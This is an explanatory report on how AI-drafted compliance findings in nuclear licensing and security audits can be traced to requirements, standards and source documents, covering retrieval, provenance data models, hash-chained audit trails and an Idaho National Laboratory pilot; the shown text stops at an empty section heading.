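# Tracing AI-generated compliance findings to requirements, standards and source documents

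## What AI-generated findings, traceability and common-cause errors are

Compliance work means checking a document, product or organisation against the rules it must meet. Its basic unit is the finding, a single conclusion such as "section 5.2 meets requirement R-17" or "the application contains no evidence for R-18". AI systems now draft and check documents that contain hundreds of such findings. Traceability is the ability to follow a finding back to the material it is based on.

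An invented finding from the review of a reactor licence reads: "Section 5.2 meets requirement R-17: the procedures keep the coolant leaving the core at or below 750 °C, the top of its operating range." To check it, a reviewer needs the wording of R-17 in the edition that binds this applicant, any technical standard that specifies how to set an operating range, and the table in the design report that contains the figure of 750. It also helps to know which model wrote the finding, which passages it used, and whether a person has changed the finding since.

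Suppose the reviewer opens the table and sees one column for the operating range, which ends at 700 °C, and another for the safety limit of 750 °C, which the plant must never exceed. The finding is wrong even though 750 appears in both the procedures and the table. Under those procedures, the plant could run day after day at the edge of what its designers consider safe.

### Requirements, standards and source documents

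A requirement is a single obligation, taken from a law, a licence, a contract or a standard. A standard is a published document in which an expert body sets out an agreed way of designing, measuring or managing something. Many standards are voluntary until a law, licence or contract adopts them, after which their clauses become requirements. Source documents, such as design reports, test records and contracts, supply the facts. A finding applies a requirement to these facts and draws a conclusion.

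In nuclear licensing, a demanding case, an operator must demonstrate that it will adequately control the risks of its operations over their whole lifetime, and must take responsibility for them, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*. The regulator's staff rely on the findings in the application when they decide whether to grant the licence. The plant's engineers rely on them afterwards, and so do people who live nearby and will never read the file. In security attestation, another kind of compliance work, an auditor examines how a company protects data, and the company's customers rely on the auditor's report. Most of these customers never see the source documents, so they have to rely on the findings instead.

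Licensing is also slow and expensive. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) puts the licensing of NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, at $500 million and seven years around 2020. A US executive order now mandates a year and a half, and the industry's research institute, EPRI, has suggested a cost of $10 million. Dave analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor projects and found that most dealings between applicants and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are exchanges of information. The NRC asks for additional information, audits the applicant's records and asks the applicant to confirm particular facts. Linking statements to their sources could answer some of those questions before the NRC has to ask them.

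### How language models produce findings

A language model working alone writes from patterns it learned in training, so it has no source passage to cite. Compliance tools therefore tend to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from passages found by a search. Software first splits the source documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, a search picks the passages that seem most relevant, and the model receives them with its instructions and writes an answer, usually with a citation. The software can produce many findings by repeating this for every requirement on a list. Each finding can go wrong in at least two places, since the search may pick the wrong passage and the model may misread the right one.

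Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes how the US Department of Energy tried the method on a licence application. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, drafted chapter 5 of an application for a generic gas-cooled reactor. The 208-page draft took about a day, where a team of people would typically need four to six weeks. The inputs were federal regulations, the NRC's public document database and three safety analyses written by human experts. Experts also wrote "skill modules", instructions that specified at each step which regulation applied and what each section had to contain, and required the model to cite its sources. An expert reviewer judged the result to be about what one would expect of a first draft.

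The department's spokesperson said the tool needed refinement in telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges, which is the mistake in the invented finding above. A citation would not have prevented that mistake, because a finding can cite the right table and still misread it. The skill modules make the tool's behaviour consistent, but they also mean that a mistake in one module could spread to every section it governs.

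Regulators also use AI in their reviews. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that the technology was shortening review timelines. So one model may draft a finding and another may help the regulator check it.

The AI Now Institute opposes using generative AI in nuclear permitting. It argues that the technology has high rates of error and invention and tends to overgeneralise scientific conclusions, while even minute errors can compromise a safety threshold. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and ORear also accept that conventional language models may produce statements that nobody can verify, and that licensing requires strict traceability and an auditable use of evidence. They would still use AI, but would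 build the drafting system around retrieval. The disagreement is partly about how often models err and partly about whether people can find the errors in time.

### Traceability in engineering

The idea of tracing a conclusion to its grounds predates language models. In the 1990s the computer scientists Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein defined requirements traceability as the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement, forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to use. Software engineers still commonly use this definition.

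For NASA's most critical classes of software, the agency's rule *SWE-052* requires each software requirement to be linked to the higher-level requirement it serves, the system hazards it bears on, a component of the design, the tests that verify it and any recorded defects. The design component must also be linked to the code. Early versions of the rule required only the link between a software requirement and the higher-level requirement. NASA later merged in the separate rules for design, code and tests, and added hazards and defects.

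Project teams usually keep these links in a traceability matrix, a table with a row for each requirement and a column for each stage of the work. Reading a row from left to right gives the forward trace, from the requirement to the test. An empty cell means the team has not yet designed, built or tested what the requirement demands. Reading from right to left gives the backward trace, which reveals "orphans", pieces of design or code that no requirement explains. If the product needs an orphan, the team adds the missing requirement. Otherwise, the orphan is an unrequested feature that adds complexity and new places for faults. A requirement may need several tests, and one test may cover several requirements.

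Safety-critical industries insist on traceability because a gap can be dangerous and hard to see. NASA's guidance gives the example of a requirement to prevent erroneous commands to a spacecraft's thrusters. Links should lead from that requirement to the control logic, and from there to tests that simulate the failure. If a link is missing, the software may pass every test the engineers thought to run and still lack that protection. An engineer who changes a requirement can also use the links to see which designs, code and tests to revisit. Maintaining the links takes labour, and NASA advises each project to make one person responsible for keeping the traceability matrix up to date.

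Compliance findings need a similar chain, with some new parts. An evidence link is a recorded connection from a finding to the exact passage, table or clause it depends on. A process record lists the model version, instructions, retrieved passages and settings used to make the finding, along with its reviewer and any later changes. Together, these form the finding's trace record. An audit trail is the time-ordered, protected collection of trace records and review decisions for a whole piece of work.

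### Common-cause failures and common-cause errors

Engineers guard against the failure of a pump by installing a second one. If each pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts, both will fail together once in ten thousand, but only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. Reliability engineers call the share of failures that comes from such causes the beta factor.

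The flood at the Blayais nuclear power plant in south-western France on 27 December 1999 is a clear example of a common-cause failure. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) describes how a storm drove waves over the site's protective dyke. Water ran into cable and steam trenches whose covers were not watertight, then through underground galleries, and burst open a fire door. It reached the basements of the fuel buildings of Units 1 and 2, which housed two low-head safety injection pumps and two containment spray pumps. These pumps belong to the emergency systems that deal mainly with breaks in the reactor's cooling circuit. Having two of each type made no difference because the water reached both, and the operator considered all of the pumps completely unavailable.

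Unit 1's essential service water system fared better. It had four pumps in two independent groups, and any one pump could supply the whole flow. The flood submerged the motors of only one group.

The water was the immediate cause, but an earlier cause was that the designers of the site's protection had not considered high storm-driven waves arriving together with high water in the estuary. The operator, Électricité de France, had already judged the dyke too low and planned to raise it in 2002. After the flood it reassessed the protection of all French nuclear plants, because a weakness in the design method might well exist wherever engineers had applied it.

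Common-cause errors are findings that are wrong for the same reason. For example, the model may have used an outdated standard throughout, or misread one table on which forty findings depend. Someone who assumes that errors are unrelated will correct the finding at hand and leave the other thirty-nine in the document.

Unlike two pumps that do the same job, two findings usually concern different requirements, so one can rarely replace the other. The closer counterpart of the second pump is a second check, by a reviewer or another model, and the danger is that whatever misled the first checker also misleads the second. Wrong findings also tend to have no effect until somebody acts on them. Reliability engineers know this problem, and the NRC's guidance on classifying common-cause failures includes components with deficiencies that would have made them fail if a demand signal had come. A wrong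 statement about an operating range is a deficiency of this sort.

### Stein's proposal for nuclear review

Adam Stein, director of nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* in July 2026. Stein (2026) argued that the important question about AI in safety review is whether anyone will catch its errors. Stein's main concern was automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Stein recommended five controls: verifying important findings independently, stating uncertainty openly, tracing findings to evidence, regularly practising review without AI, and naming who is responsible for each judgment.

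Stein describes a traceability control under which a reader should be able to trace each AI-generated finding to what it rests on: a regulatory requirement, a technical standard, a source document or a factual claim. The paper's main text joins these four with "or", but one of its tables uses "and". If one link were enough, the finding about the coolant could cite only R-17 and leave out the table where the mistake lies. A useful rule would have to require a link to everything the conclusion depends on.

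Stein gives three purposes for these links: to enable verification, support auditability, and let organisations identify common-cause errors that would stay hidden if people reviewed conclusions one at a time. The paper reports no trial of whether traceability achieves any of them. Stein notes that large-scale use of AI in nuclear regulatory review is still limited, so there is little direct evidence from practice, and calls the contribution anticipatory. All three purposes still need to be tested, and each depends on different conditions.

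Verifying a finding requires a cited passage that supports it and a reviewer who reads that passage carefully. Auditing it requires that an outsider be able to reconstruct, months or years later, what the model received, what it wrote and who approved it. A link to a web page that has since changed would be little help.

The claim about common-cause errors goes furthest, because it concerns what a collection of links can reveal that no single link can. Four invented findings from the coolant example show the idea:

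| Finding | Requirement | Source of the figures or facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | R-17: coolant temperature stays within its operating range | Design report, table 5-3 | Met |
| F-2 | R-22: coolant pressure stays within its operating range | Design report, table 5-3 | Met |
| F-3 | R-31: operators complete training before start-up | Training plan, section 2 | Met |
| F-4 | R-40: an alarm sounds when a value leaves its operating range | Design report, table 5-3 | Met |

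A reviewer who discovers that F-1 confuses the two columns of table 5-3 can sort the list by source and next check F-2 and F-4, which may contain the same error. Without the third column, the reviewer would have to guess which findings share the problem or recheck all of them. The method depends on the shared cause being visible in the record. If the model confuses limits with ranges in any table it reads, the wrong findings may cite a dozen different documents, and sorting by source will not group them.

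## What a trace record contains

Each row in the table of four findings lists one source for the facts. That is enough to sort the findings, but checking one requires more detail. The invented record below is for F-1, which incorrectly uses the coolant's safety limit as the top of its operating range.

### The record of one finding

The first half of the record lists the evidence links:

| Link | Type | Document and version | Place | Quoted text |
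|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Governs | Licence conditions, 2025 edition | R-17 | "Coolant temperature shall stay within its operating range." |
| L-2 | Governs | Standard S-40, third edition | Clause 6.2 | "The operating range shall end below the safety limit." |
| L-3 | Supports | Operating procedures, revision C | Section 5.2, page 41 | "Keep the core outlet at or below 750 °C." |
| L-4 | Supports | Design report, revision 4 | Page 88, table 5-3, row "core outlet", column "safety limit" | "750 °C" |
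| L-5 | Contradicts | Design report, revision 4 | Page 88, table 5-3, row "core outlet", column "operating range" | "up to 700 °C" |

The model produced the first four links, and the reviewer added L-5 after noticing the mistake. Each link names an edition or revision because the wording of a clause or a value in a table may change in the next one. The quoted text lets readers see what the finding relies on without opening the file, and helps them find the passage again if a later revision moves it. NASA similarly advises software teams to consider putting the text of each requirement beside its identifier in the traceability matrix.

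The link types separate rules from facts, and facts that support the conclusion from facts that count against it. A fourth type, "calculated from", would apply if F-1 stated a margin of 50 °C, because that figure is not in the design report and has to be calculated by subtracting one cell from another. A link's type is a claim by whoever made the link and can be wrong, as it was when the model labelled L-4 as support.

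Each link also holds a content hash of the file, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash. A reviewer can later recalculate the hash to check whether a file is the one the model read, even if someone has since saved another version under the same name.

The second half is the process record:

| Field | Entry for F-1 |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version |
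| Instructions | Skill module "operating ranges", version 12 |
| Search index | Index 31, built from 214 documents |
| Passages retrieved | Eight, in ranked order; the draft cites four |
| Settings | Temperature 0; at most eight passages |
| Time of drafting | 9 March 2026, 14:02 |
| Original text | "Section 5.2 meets requirement R-17 …" |
| Reviewer | Licensing engineer, by name |
| Decision | Rejected, 11 March 2026 |
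| Edits | Conclusion changed from "met" to "not met"; L-5 added |

Temperature, in this table, is a model setting that controls how much the wording varies from one run to the next.

The retrieved passages help explain the mistake. If one of the eight contained all of table 5-3 with its headings, the model misread the table. If the software had separated part of the table from its headings when splitting the document, that would have caused the error, and other findings that rely on long tables would be worth rechecking.

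The record keeps both the model's original text and the corrected version. If a tool overwrote the draft, nothing would show that the model had confused the two columns. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general models of provenance (the history of how something was made) do not directly specify how to represent prompts, corrections, rejected suggestions or a person's validation of the result. A compliance team therefore has to define these fields itself.

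### Why the links form a graph

F-1 has five links, and table 5-3 also supports F-2 and F-4. When findings share sources, the links form a graph, a network of items joined by arrows. Lula, a tool that checks security controls automatically, has a smaller example on its *Assessment Results* documentation page, where a diagram shows one observation linked to two findings.

As with a traceability matrix, people can follow the links in either direction. A backward query starts from a finding and collects everything it depends on. For F-1, it collects R-17, clause 6.2, the procedures, the table, the skill module and the model version. A forward query starts from one of these and collects every finding that depends on it, as we did for table 5-3 by sorting the four findings by source. It should also collect anything built on those findings, such as a summary stating that chapter 5 meets all its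 operating-range requirements. The results are possible errors to check, since a finding can depend on a faulty table and still be right.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) describes a system that answers such queries for AI agents, which are models that choose and carry out steps for themselves. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model scores the possible control settings, and an agent built on a language model chooses one. Each choice informs the next, so one bad choice can affect every later layer, and there can be thousands. A backward query finds which input led to a choice, and a forward query finds which later outputs the choice affected. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The demonstration shows that the graph can hold the answers, but it does not measure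 whether people find errors faster with the graph.

The usefulness of a query depends on how precisely the links identify the source. Suppose 120 findings cite the design report, and 12 of those use table 5-3. If the links identify only the report, a correction to the table would require rechecking all 120 findings. Links to the table reduce the number to 12, and links to cells reduce it to the few that use the corrected figure. Software can group cell-level links by table or document, but it cannot recover the cell from a link that identifies only the document.

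Fine links also make some errors easier to see. A reviewer who follows a page-level link for F-1 will find 750 on page 88, as expected, but the cell-level link includes the column heading "safety limit", which conflicts with a finding about the operating range. A very narrow link can leave out a footnote or previous sentence that limits what the cited words mean, so it is safer to link to the cell and keep the surrounding page within reach. Fine links are also more work to maintain, because a revised report may move or split the table.

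### Coverage and negative findings

The audit trail needs a separate list of all the requirements in scope, so that software can compare it with the findings and identify any requirement that everybody forgot. Suppose 60 requirements are in scope and 58 have findings. One of the other two applies only to water-cooled reactors, so the team has excluded it and written down the reason. Nobody has assessed the other. Without a list of exclusions, the two would look alike. Software can also compare the source documents with the findings to identify documents that no finding cites, which may contain facts nobody has considered.

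Coverage measures whether someone reached a conclusion, so F-1 counted as covered while it was still wrong.

A negative finding has no passage to quote, so its record should document the search instead. For example, if R-18 requires a yearly test of the backup temperature sensors and the finding is "the application contains no evidence for R-18", the record should contain the search terms, the index version, the documents in the index, the closest passages the search returned and any files the software could not read. If 6 of the 214 documents were scanned maintenance schedules with no readable text, the test might well be in one of them, and the accurate conclusion is that the search found no evidence in the other 208. A finding of "no problem found" needs the same fields, because without them a reader cannot tell a thorough search from one that failed to run.

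### Two public data models: PROV and OSCAL

Organisations can take part of the structure from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standards body's specification that defines a general vocabulary for provenance. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a table or a paragraph. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. Named relations connect these types. For example, an activity "used" one entity, and another entity "was generated by" the activity.

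PROV treats using something and deriving something from it as separate relations. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the drafting run for F-1 used eight passages, but the finding is claimed to derive from only four. The specification deliberately leaves open how to establish a derivation. This is a gap for language models because the usual evidence is a citation the model wrote, and the model may have relied on a passage it did not cite.

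Other parts of PROV also fit a compliance record closely. A plan is a set of intended steps and can represent the skill module. A revision links the corrected finding to the first draft. Invalidation marks when an entity stops being valid, such as when a new edition replaces a standard. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements with its own provenance, so an outsider can check who compiled the trail and when.

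Souza and colleagues' extension for language models records each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. The system stores the model's name, provider and temperature with the call. The name alone may not be enough for compliance work if the provider updates the model without renaming it.

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is closer to an auditor's report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it for security assessments, where a "control" is roughly a requirement. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, a results file identifies the controls the assessors actually reviewed and contains a log of their actions, their observations, and the findings that result from the observations and any identified risks. NIST's *Assessment Results Model v1.2.2 XML Format Index* lists fields for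 included and excluded controls, which a coverage check needs.

An OSCAL finding has a target, which is the control statement or objective it judges, and a status of "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". An observation describes what the assessor did and lists one or more methods, such as examining, interviewing or testing. It also includes the collection date, an optional expiry date, and links to relevant evidence. Both findings and observations can include their origin, which may be a tool, a person or an organisation.

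F-1 fits the two models as follows:

| Part of the record | PROV | OSCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Text of F-1 | Entity | Finding |
| R-17 | Entity | Target of the finding |
| Corrected conclusion, "not met" | Attribute of the finding | Status "not-satisfied" |
| Cited cell of table 5-3 | Entity from which F-1 derives | Relevant evidence in an observation |
| Retrieved passage that F-1 does not cite | Entity that the drafting run used | Property that the organisation adds |
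| Drafting run | Activity | Entry in the assessment log |
| Model | Software agent | Origin of type "tool" |
| Reviewer | Person | Origin of type "party" |
| Skill module | Plan | Activity with steps, or an added property |
| Reviewer's correction | Revision | New version of the results file |
| Hash of the design report | Attribute of the report | Hash on an attached resource |

OSCAL is better for recording the conclusion and PROV is better for recording the process, so a team may want to use both. Neither is strict enough to ensure traceability. NIST's field definitions for OSCAL require a finding to have a title, a description and a target, but related observations are optional, and so is the evidence within an observation. A valid file can therefore contain a finding with no evidence. OSCAL's status field also has only two values, and neither fits "no evidence found" well. An assessor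 would have to choose "not-satisfied" and explain why in a separate reason field, which accepts an organisation's own values. An organisation that adopts OSCAL for AI-generated findings would need to add stricter rules, such as rejecting any finding without a link to a passage.

### Protecting the record against changes

A trace record is of little use in a dispute if someone could have rewritten it afterwards. One protection is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones. A correction is added as a new entry, and the original stays in place.

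A hash chain makes tampering visible even if someone gets around that rule. Each entry contains a hash calculated from its own contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is the hash function. Suppose entry 1 holds the draft of F-1, entry 2 the reviewer's rejection and entry 3 the approval of the corrected text. If someone later changes "rejected" to "accepted" in entry 2, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, entry 3 no longer matches its own, which depends on entry 2's old hash. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash of every entry from entry 2 to the end of the log.

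*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a three-layer design built around such a chain. The capture layer collects events from the software and from people, and the store layer writes them to an append-only log. In the use layer, auditors verify the chain, reconstruct a timeline, compare versions and export evidence. Every event has a small set of common fields, including a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, its own hash and the previous event's hash.

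Human decisions go into the same log as technical events. Each approval, waiver of a normal control or formal attestation gets its own entry, with the person responsible, the reasons and the scope. The design also versions prompts and search indexes, so each change has an author and a date. An industry can add a profile that makes further fields or steps compulsory, such as a recorded approval before any deployment. Profiles could also supply the stricter rules that OSCAL lacks.

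Ojewale and colleagues use the example of an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could establish from the trail which model version and prompt template were live that day and who had approved them. They would still have to analyse other records and interview staff to learn why the customer received that advice. The paper states that a trail establishes the order of events but does not show that one caused another.

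The design covers a model's life from training to deployment. Its common fields do not include a finding or a cited passage, so a compliance team would have to add both. The paper's small open-source library starts its chain from the fixed word "GENESIS" and includes a program that replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. The library shows that the logging is practical, but the paper leaves the question of whether auditors make good use of the logs to later studies.

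A plain hash chain can't reliably reveal tampering when the organisation under review also keeps the log. Anyone who can replace the whole file can recalculate every hash, and the new chain will pass the replay. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a valid chain. The remedy is to keep part of the check outside the log-keeper's control. The paper's stronger options include digital signatures, which need a secret key, and anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service. A regulator that received the latest hash every week could detect any later change to the entries that hash covers.

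Even then, the protection cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. It also does not show whether a finding is true. The first version of F-1, with the wrong column and the wrong conclusion, would pass every integrity check.

### What can be reproduced later

Compliance files often outlast the software that produced them. Many language models are hosted on the provider's computers, and the provider can retire them. A regulator who questions F-1 five years later may be unable to run the same model.

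Anyone with revision 4 of the design report can do the most important check without the model, by confirming the report's hash, opening table 5-3 and seeing which column contains 750. If F-1 had included a calculated margin, they could also redo the subtraction. These checks are possible only if the organisation has kept the files, and the law may set how long it must keep them.

The team can repeat the search if it has kept the index and the search software. But many search systems use a second model to turn each question into numbers before looking for similar passages. If a provider hosts that model too, it may also become unavailable, and the stored list of retrieved passages is then the only evidence of what the search returned.

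The drafting step is the hardest to repeat. Once the model is no longer available, only its stored response remains. A newer model can answer the same prompt, but its answer is a separate judgement and does little to explain why the first model went wrong. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid the problem by archiving the model.

Rerunning a prompt may produce different output even while the model is still available. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't guarantee identical text. Souza and colleagues describe workflows run by AI agents as non-deterministic because the agents adapt their decisions to new data and earlier results. A rerun may take different steps, so the record of an agent's work needs to include every model call in order, as well as the final answer.

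Repeated runs can show how much this variation affects a finding. If a team gives the model the F-1 prompt twenty times and gets "met" fourteen times and "not met" six times, the finding is unstable and needs a person's judgment. A single stored answer would not show that instability. The team has to do the repeated runs while the model is still available, and store every answer. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) notes that systems for managing scientific computing already keep past runs so that researchers can query and compare them. When two stored runs have the same prompt, passages, settings and model version but different conclusions, the difference probably arose in the model's output.

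Reproduction also conflicts with privacy. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favour metadata over raw text, and their library stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. That suits a bank chatbot that handles customers' personal details. A team can use a hash to confirm that a surviving copy of a prompt is genuine, but can't recover the prompt from the hash. For a compliance finding, the team therefore has to keep the full prompt, passages and response, if necessary in a restricted store that the log refers to.

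## How links to sources are attached during drafting and checking

Software can create evidence links before, during or after drafting. At Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, Mandelli and colleagues built a system that labels every passage as it reads the source documents, before drafting starts. They tried it on the safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a research reactor at Idaho State University. The reactor's licensed maximum power is only 5 watts, according to the university's *AGN-201 Nuclear Reactor*, but even a reactor this small needs a full report. An NRC guide, NUREG-1537, specifies the topics each section must cover.

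### Preparing the source documents

INL's software splits each document at its headings, so a paragraph about coolant flow stays in one piece. A common alternative is to cut the text at a fixed length, which can separate a rule from its exception. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, whose first version used pieces of 500 to 800 tokens (words or parts of words).

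The INL software keeps each table as one passage, with its caption, column headings and page number. For table 5-3 in the coolant example, this would keep the labels "operating range" and "safety limit" with their values. Some tables in the scanned files had their section heading on the previous page, so the software goes through the text twice, first to map the sections and then to assign each table to its section.

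Each passage then gets a small record, which the paper calls an evidence contract. It contains the document's name and file path, the page, the section title, the time the software read it and a content hash. The record stays with the passage through every later stage. A reviewer could use its location fields to find the page with table 5-3, but not the cell.

A registry tracks the amendment number and effective date of each document. It marks the newest version as active, older versions as superseded, and outside guidance as reference. The search gives priority to active documents and uses superseded ones only when the active ones lack enough evidence. This fallback prevents some gaps, but it can bring an outdated figure into the draft.

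### Finding passages with two searches

For each section of the draft, the software runs two searches, one by meaning and one by keyword. The search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, up to a maximum of 1. This search can match "primary coolant pressure" to a passage about "reactor coolant system operating conditions". The keyword search is better at finding exact identifiers, such as the regulation number 10 CFR 50.46.

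The two searches score passages on different scales, so the software merges them by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each passage's position in the two lists. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, found that the method consistently gave better results than any of the individual search systems it combined. INL's version gives the keyword search more weight:

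score = 1.0 / (60 + *m* + 1) + 1.5 / (60 + *k* + 1)

Here *m* is the passage's position in the meaning-based list and *k* its position in the keyword list, counting the top result as 0. An invented example has two passages:

| Passage | Meaning-based search | Keyword search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st: 1.0 / 61 = 0.0164 | 10th: 1.5 / 70 = 0.0214 | 0.0378 |
| B | 3rd: 1.0 / 63 = 0.0159 | 2nd: 1.5 / 62 = 0.0242 | 0.0401 |

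Passage B comes first because it ranked high in both searches. The formula favours agreement so strongly that a passage ranked 30th on both lists (0.0278) scores higher than one ranked first on the keyword list and missing from the other (0.0246). As a result, a clause that only one search ranks highly could be missed.

Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, tested an alternative that scores each passage by its best position in any list. On questions about Korean research regulations, this method placed an average of 63.8% of the relevant rules in the top ten, compared with 62.9% for an equally weighted sum. Its advantage came from one group of questions, most of which spanned several documents. In that group, it found 44.0% of the relevant rules, compared with 36.2% for the sum. The sum did slightly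 better on the other groups.

INL's software adds related material from a knowledge graph, such as the sections before and after each passage and the standards it cites. The model receives this package and can't search for more. De Costa and colleagues used a similar design at Ontario Power Generation and found that the model couldn't recover when the fixed search missed the right passage. Their later version lets the model rephrase its query, search again and open a whole document if the first results look promising.

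### Drafting with citations and gap markers

Before the model writes anything, a sufficiency check compares the retrieved passages with each topic that NUREG-1537 requires. A topic counts as covered if at least one passage reaches a similarity of 0.40 for a system description, 0.35 for a parameter value, 0.30 for a design basis or 0.20 for an analysis result. The software shows an analyst any topic that lacks evidence, and the analyst can add documents or change the search before drafting starts.

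A template called a section directive, similar to the skill modules in the Department of Energy's demonstration, lists the required topics and suggests where to search. It also lists systems the reactor doesn't have, so that the model doesn't describe them by mistake. For example, general NRC guidance discusses emergency core cooling at length, and a model that reads it may describe a cooling system that doesn't exist at Idaho State. If the directive lists a system as absent, the software inserts a short statement saying so without using the model.

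For the other sections, the model must cite a passage for every factual claim. The software keeps the cited draft as the audit record and makes a clean copy for reading. If the passages don't cover a required topic, the model must insert a gap marker that reads "INFORMATION NOT AVAILABLE" and names the topic. The software combines these markers with the results of the sufficiency check into a list of gaps for the licensing team. Information marked as missing may still be elsewhere in the files.

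### Checking the draft

The software next compares each sentence with every passage in the package. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.30, it flags the sentence for a person to review. It doesn't delete the sentence, because an introductory remark may not need a source. The team can also have a second model judge whether the passages contradict or fail to support the flagged sentences.

This check can catch a sentence about a subject that the passages never mention, but it can miss an unsupported sentence that uses similar wording to a passage. The incorrect draft of F-1 shares most of its terms with table 5-3, so it would probably score well above 0.30. In that case the second model would not check it, because it reviews only flagged sentences. A sentence with the wrong citation can also pass, because the software compares it with all the passages rather than only the one it cites.

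In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited tools that use a similarity cutoff to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. In one held-out example, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96. The audited production tool caught none of 56 such changes in meaning. Its scores were least useful for changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantities, both of which can reverse a compliance finding. Frias also tested nine embedding set-ups at five cutoffs in common use, including 0.30. Their median accuracy was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test sets were small and compared pairs of short statements rather than a sentence with a long passage, so the exact figures may not apply to INL's check.

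Numbers cause similar problems for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the correct answer higher 54% of the time.

A second model that reads the text detects errors more accurately than a similarity-based score. In *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025), GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of factual errors in answers written by ChatGPT and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound answers. Sinha estimated that a similarity-based score set to catch the same share of errors would wrongly flag about 78% of the sound answers. These are older models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that INL's second model should review every sentence.

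The last check is for contradictions between sections. The software collects values with units from the whole draft and flags any parameter whose value varies, such as a rated power of 5 W in one chapter and 5.5 W in another. It compares the values as text, so it would also flag 500 psi and 3.45 MPa, which are the same pressure. It would miss a wrong value that every section repeated.

### Results of the AGN-201M pilot

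The team loaded about 140 documents, including the licence conditions, a 2024 amendment to the safety analysis report, older reports from 2003 and 2021, and NRC guidance. NUREG-1537 called for 53 sections. The paper counts six as covered by declarations that a system was absent, and the model drafted the other 47 in about 90 minutes.

The drafts contained 201 gap markers across 28 sections. Mandelli and colleagues consider these useful because a human author might have left out the missing facts without saying so, and because the markers showed the team which documents to look for. The count doesn't include gaps the model failed to mark.

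The team's review after the run found several kinds of failure:

| Failure | Cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Three sections repeated themselves, one for over 180,000 characters | The model looped on gap markers, and its output had no length limit | A limit of 4,096 tokens |
| One section on the control system stopped early | The evidence left too little room within the model's context window | 4 passages instead of 16 |
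| Two sections had errors about the fuel | The search returned guidance for other types of reactor | A search hint naming this reactor's fuel |
| Six unsupported claims concerned systems the reactor lacks | The team had not yet declared those systems absent | The missing declarations |

The paper's results table lists four critical factual errors, but its text describes only two, both about the fuel. One section left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. The other called the fuel highly enriched uranium, when the reactor uses low-enriched uranium.

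The reactor's NRC licence specifies uranium "enriched to 20%", which is also the usual boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, so the figure alone may not show which label applies. INL's *NSUF 25-5378*, a project page about analysing this fuel, describes it as HALEU, the most enriched kind of low-enriched uranium. But the paper attributes the mistake to the search, which returned general NRC guidance because the section directive was too vague to direct it to the reactor's own documents.

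A sentence like this can cite a real NRC document and still describe the wrong reactor's fuel. The registry already marks such guidance as "reference". A rule allowing reference documents to support statements about requirements, but not facts about the reactor, might have prevented the error.

The scan for conflicting values found three conflicts. Chapters 4 and 13 gave different figures for rated thermal power because one source used a design limit from before an amendment. The outdated figure had reached the draft despite the version marks. Two sections gave coolant flow rates measured under different conditions, so both figures may have been right. Chapters 4 and 14 gave different values for the core's excess reactivity, the margin by which it could exceed a steady chain reaction. The team resolved all three within one working day.

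The system's own developers redrafted nine sections after adjusting the directives and settings, but not the code, and reported that no unsupported claims remained. The paper describes no outside review or comparison with a human draft, and doesn't report how many sentences the 0.30 check flagged or how many errors it caught. The developers added a hint about the fuel after discovering the mistake, so that fix is little evidence that the next reactor's directives will be specific enough. Reducing the evidence for one section from 16 passages to 4 made the section fit, but may have removed something it needed.

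### Adding citations after the text is written

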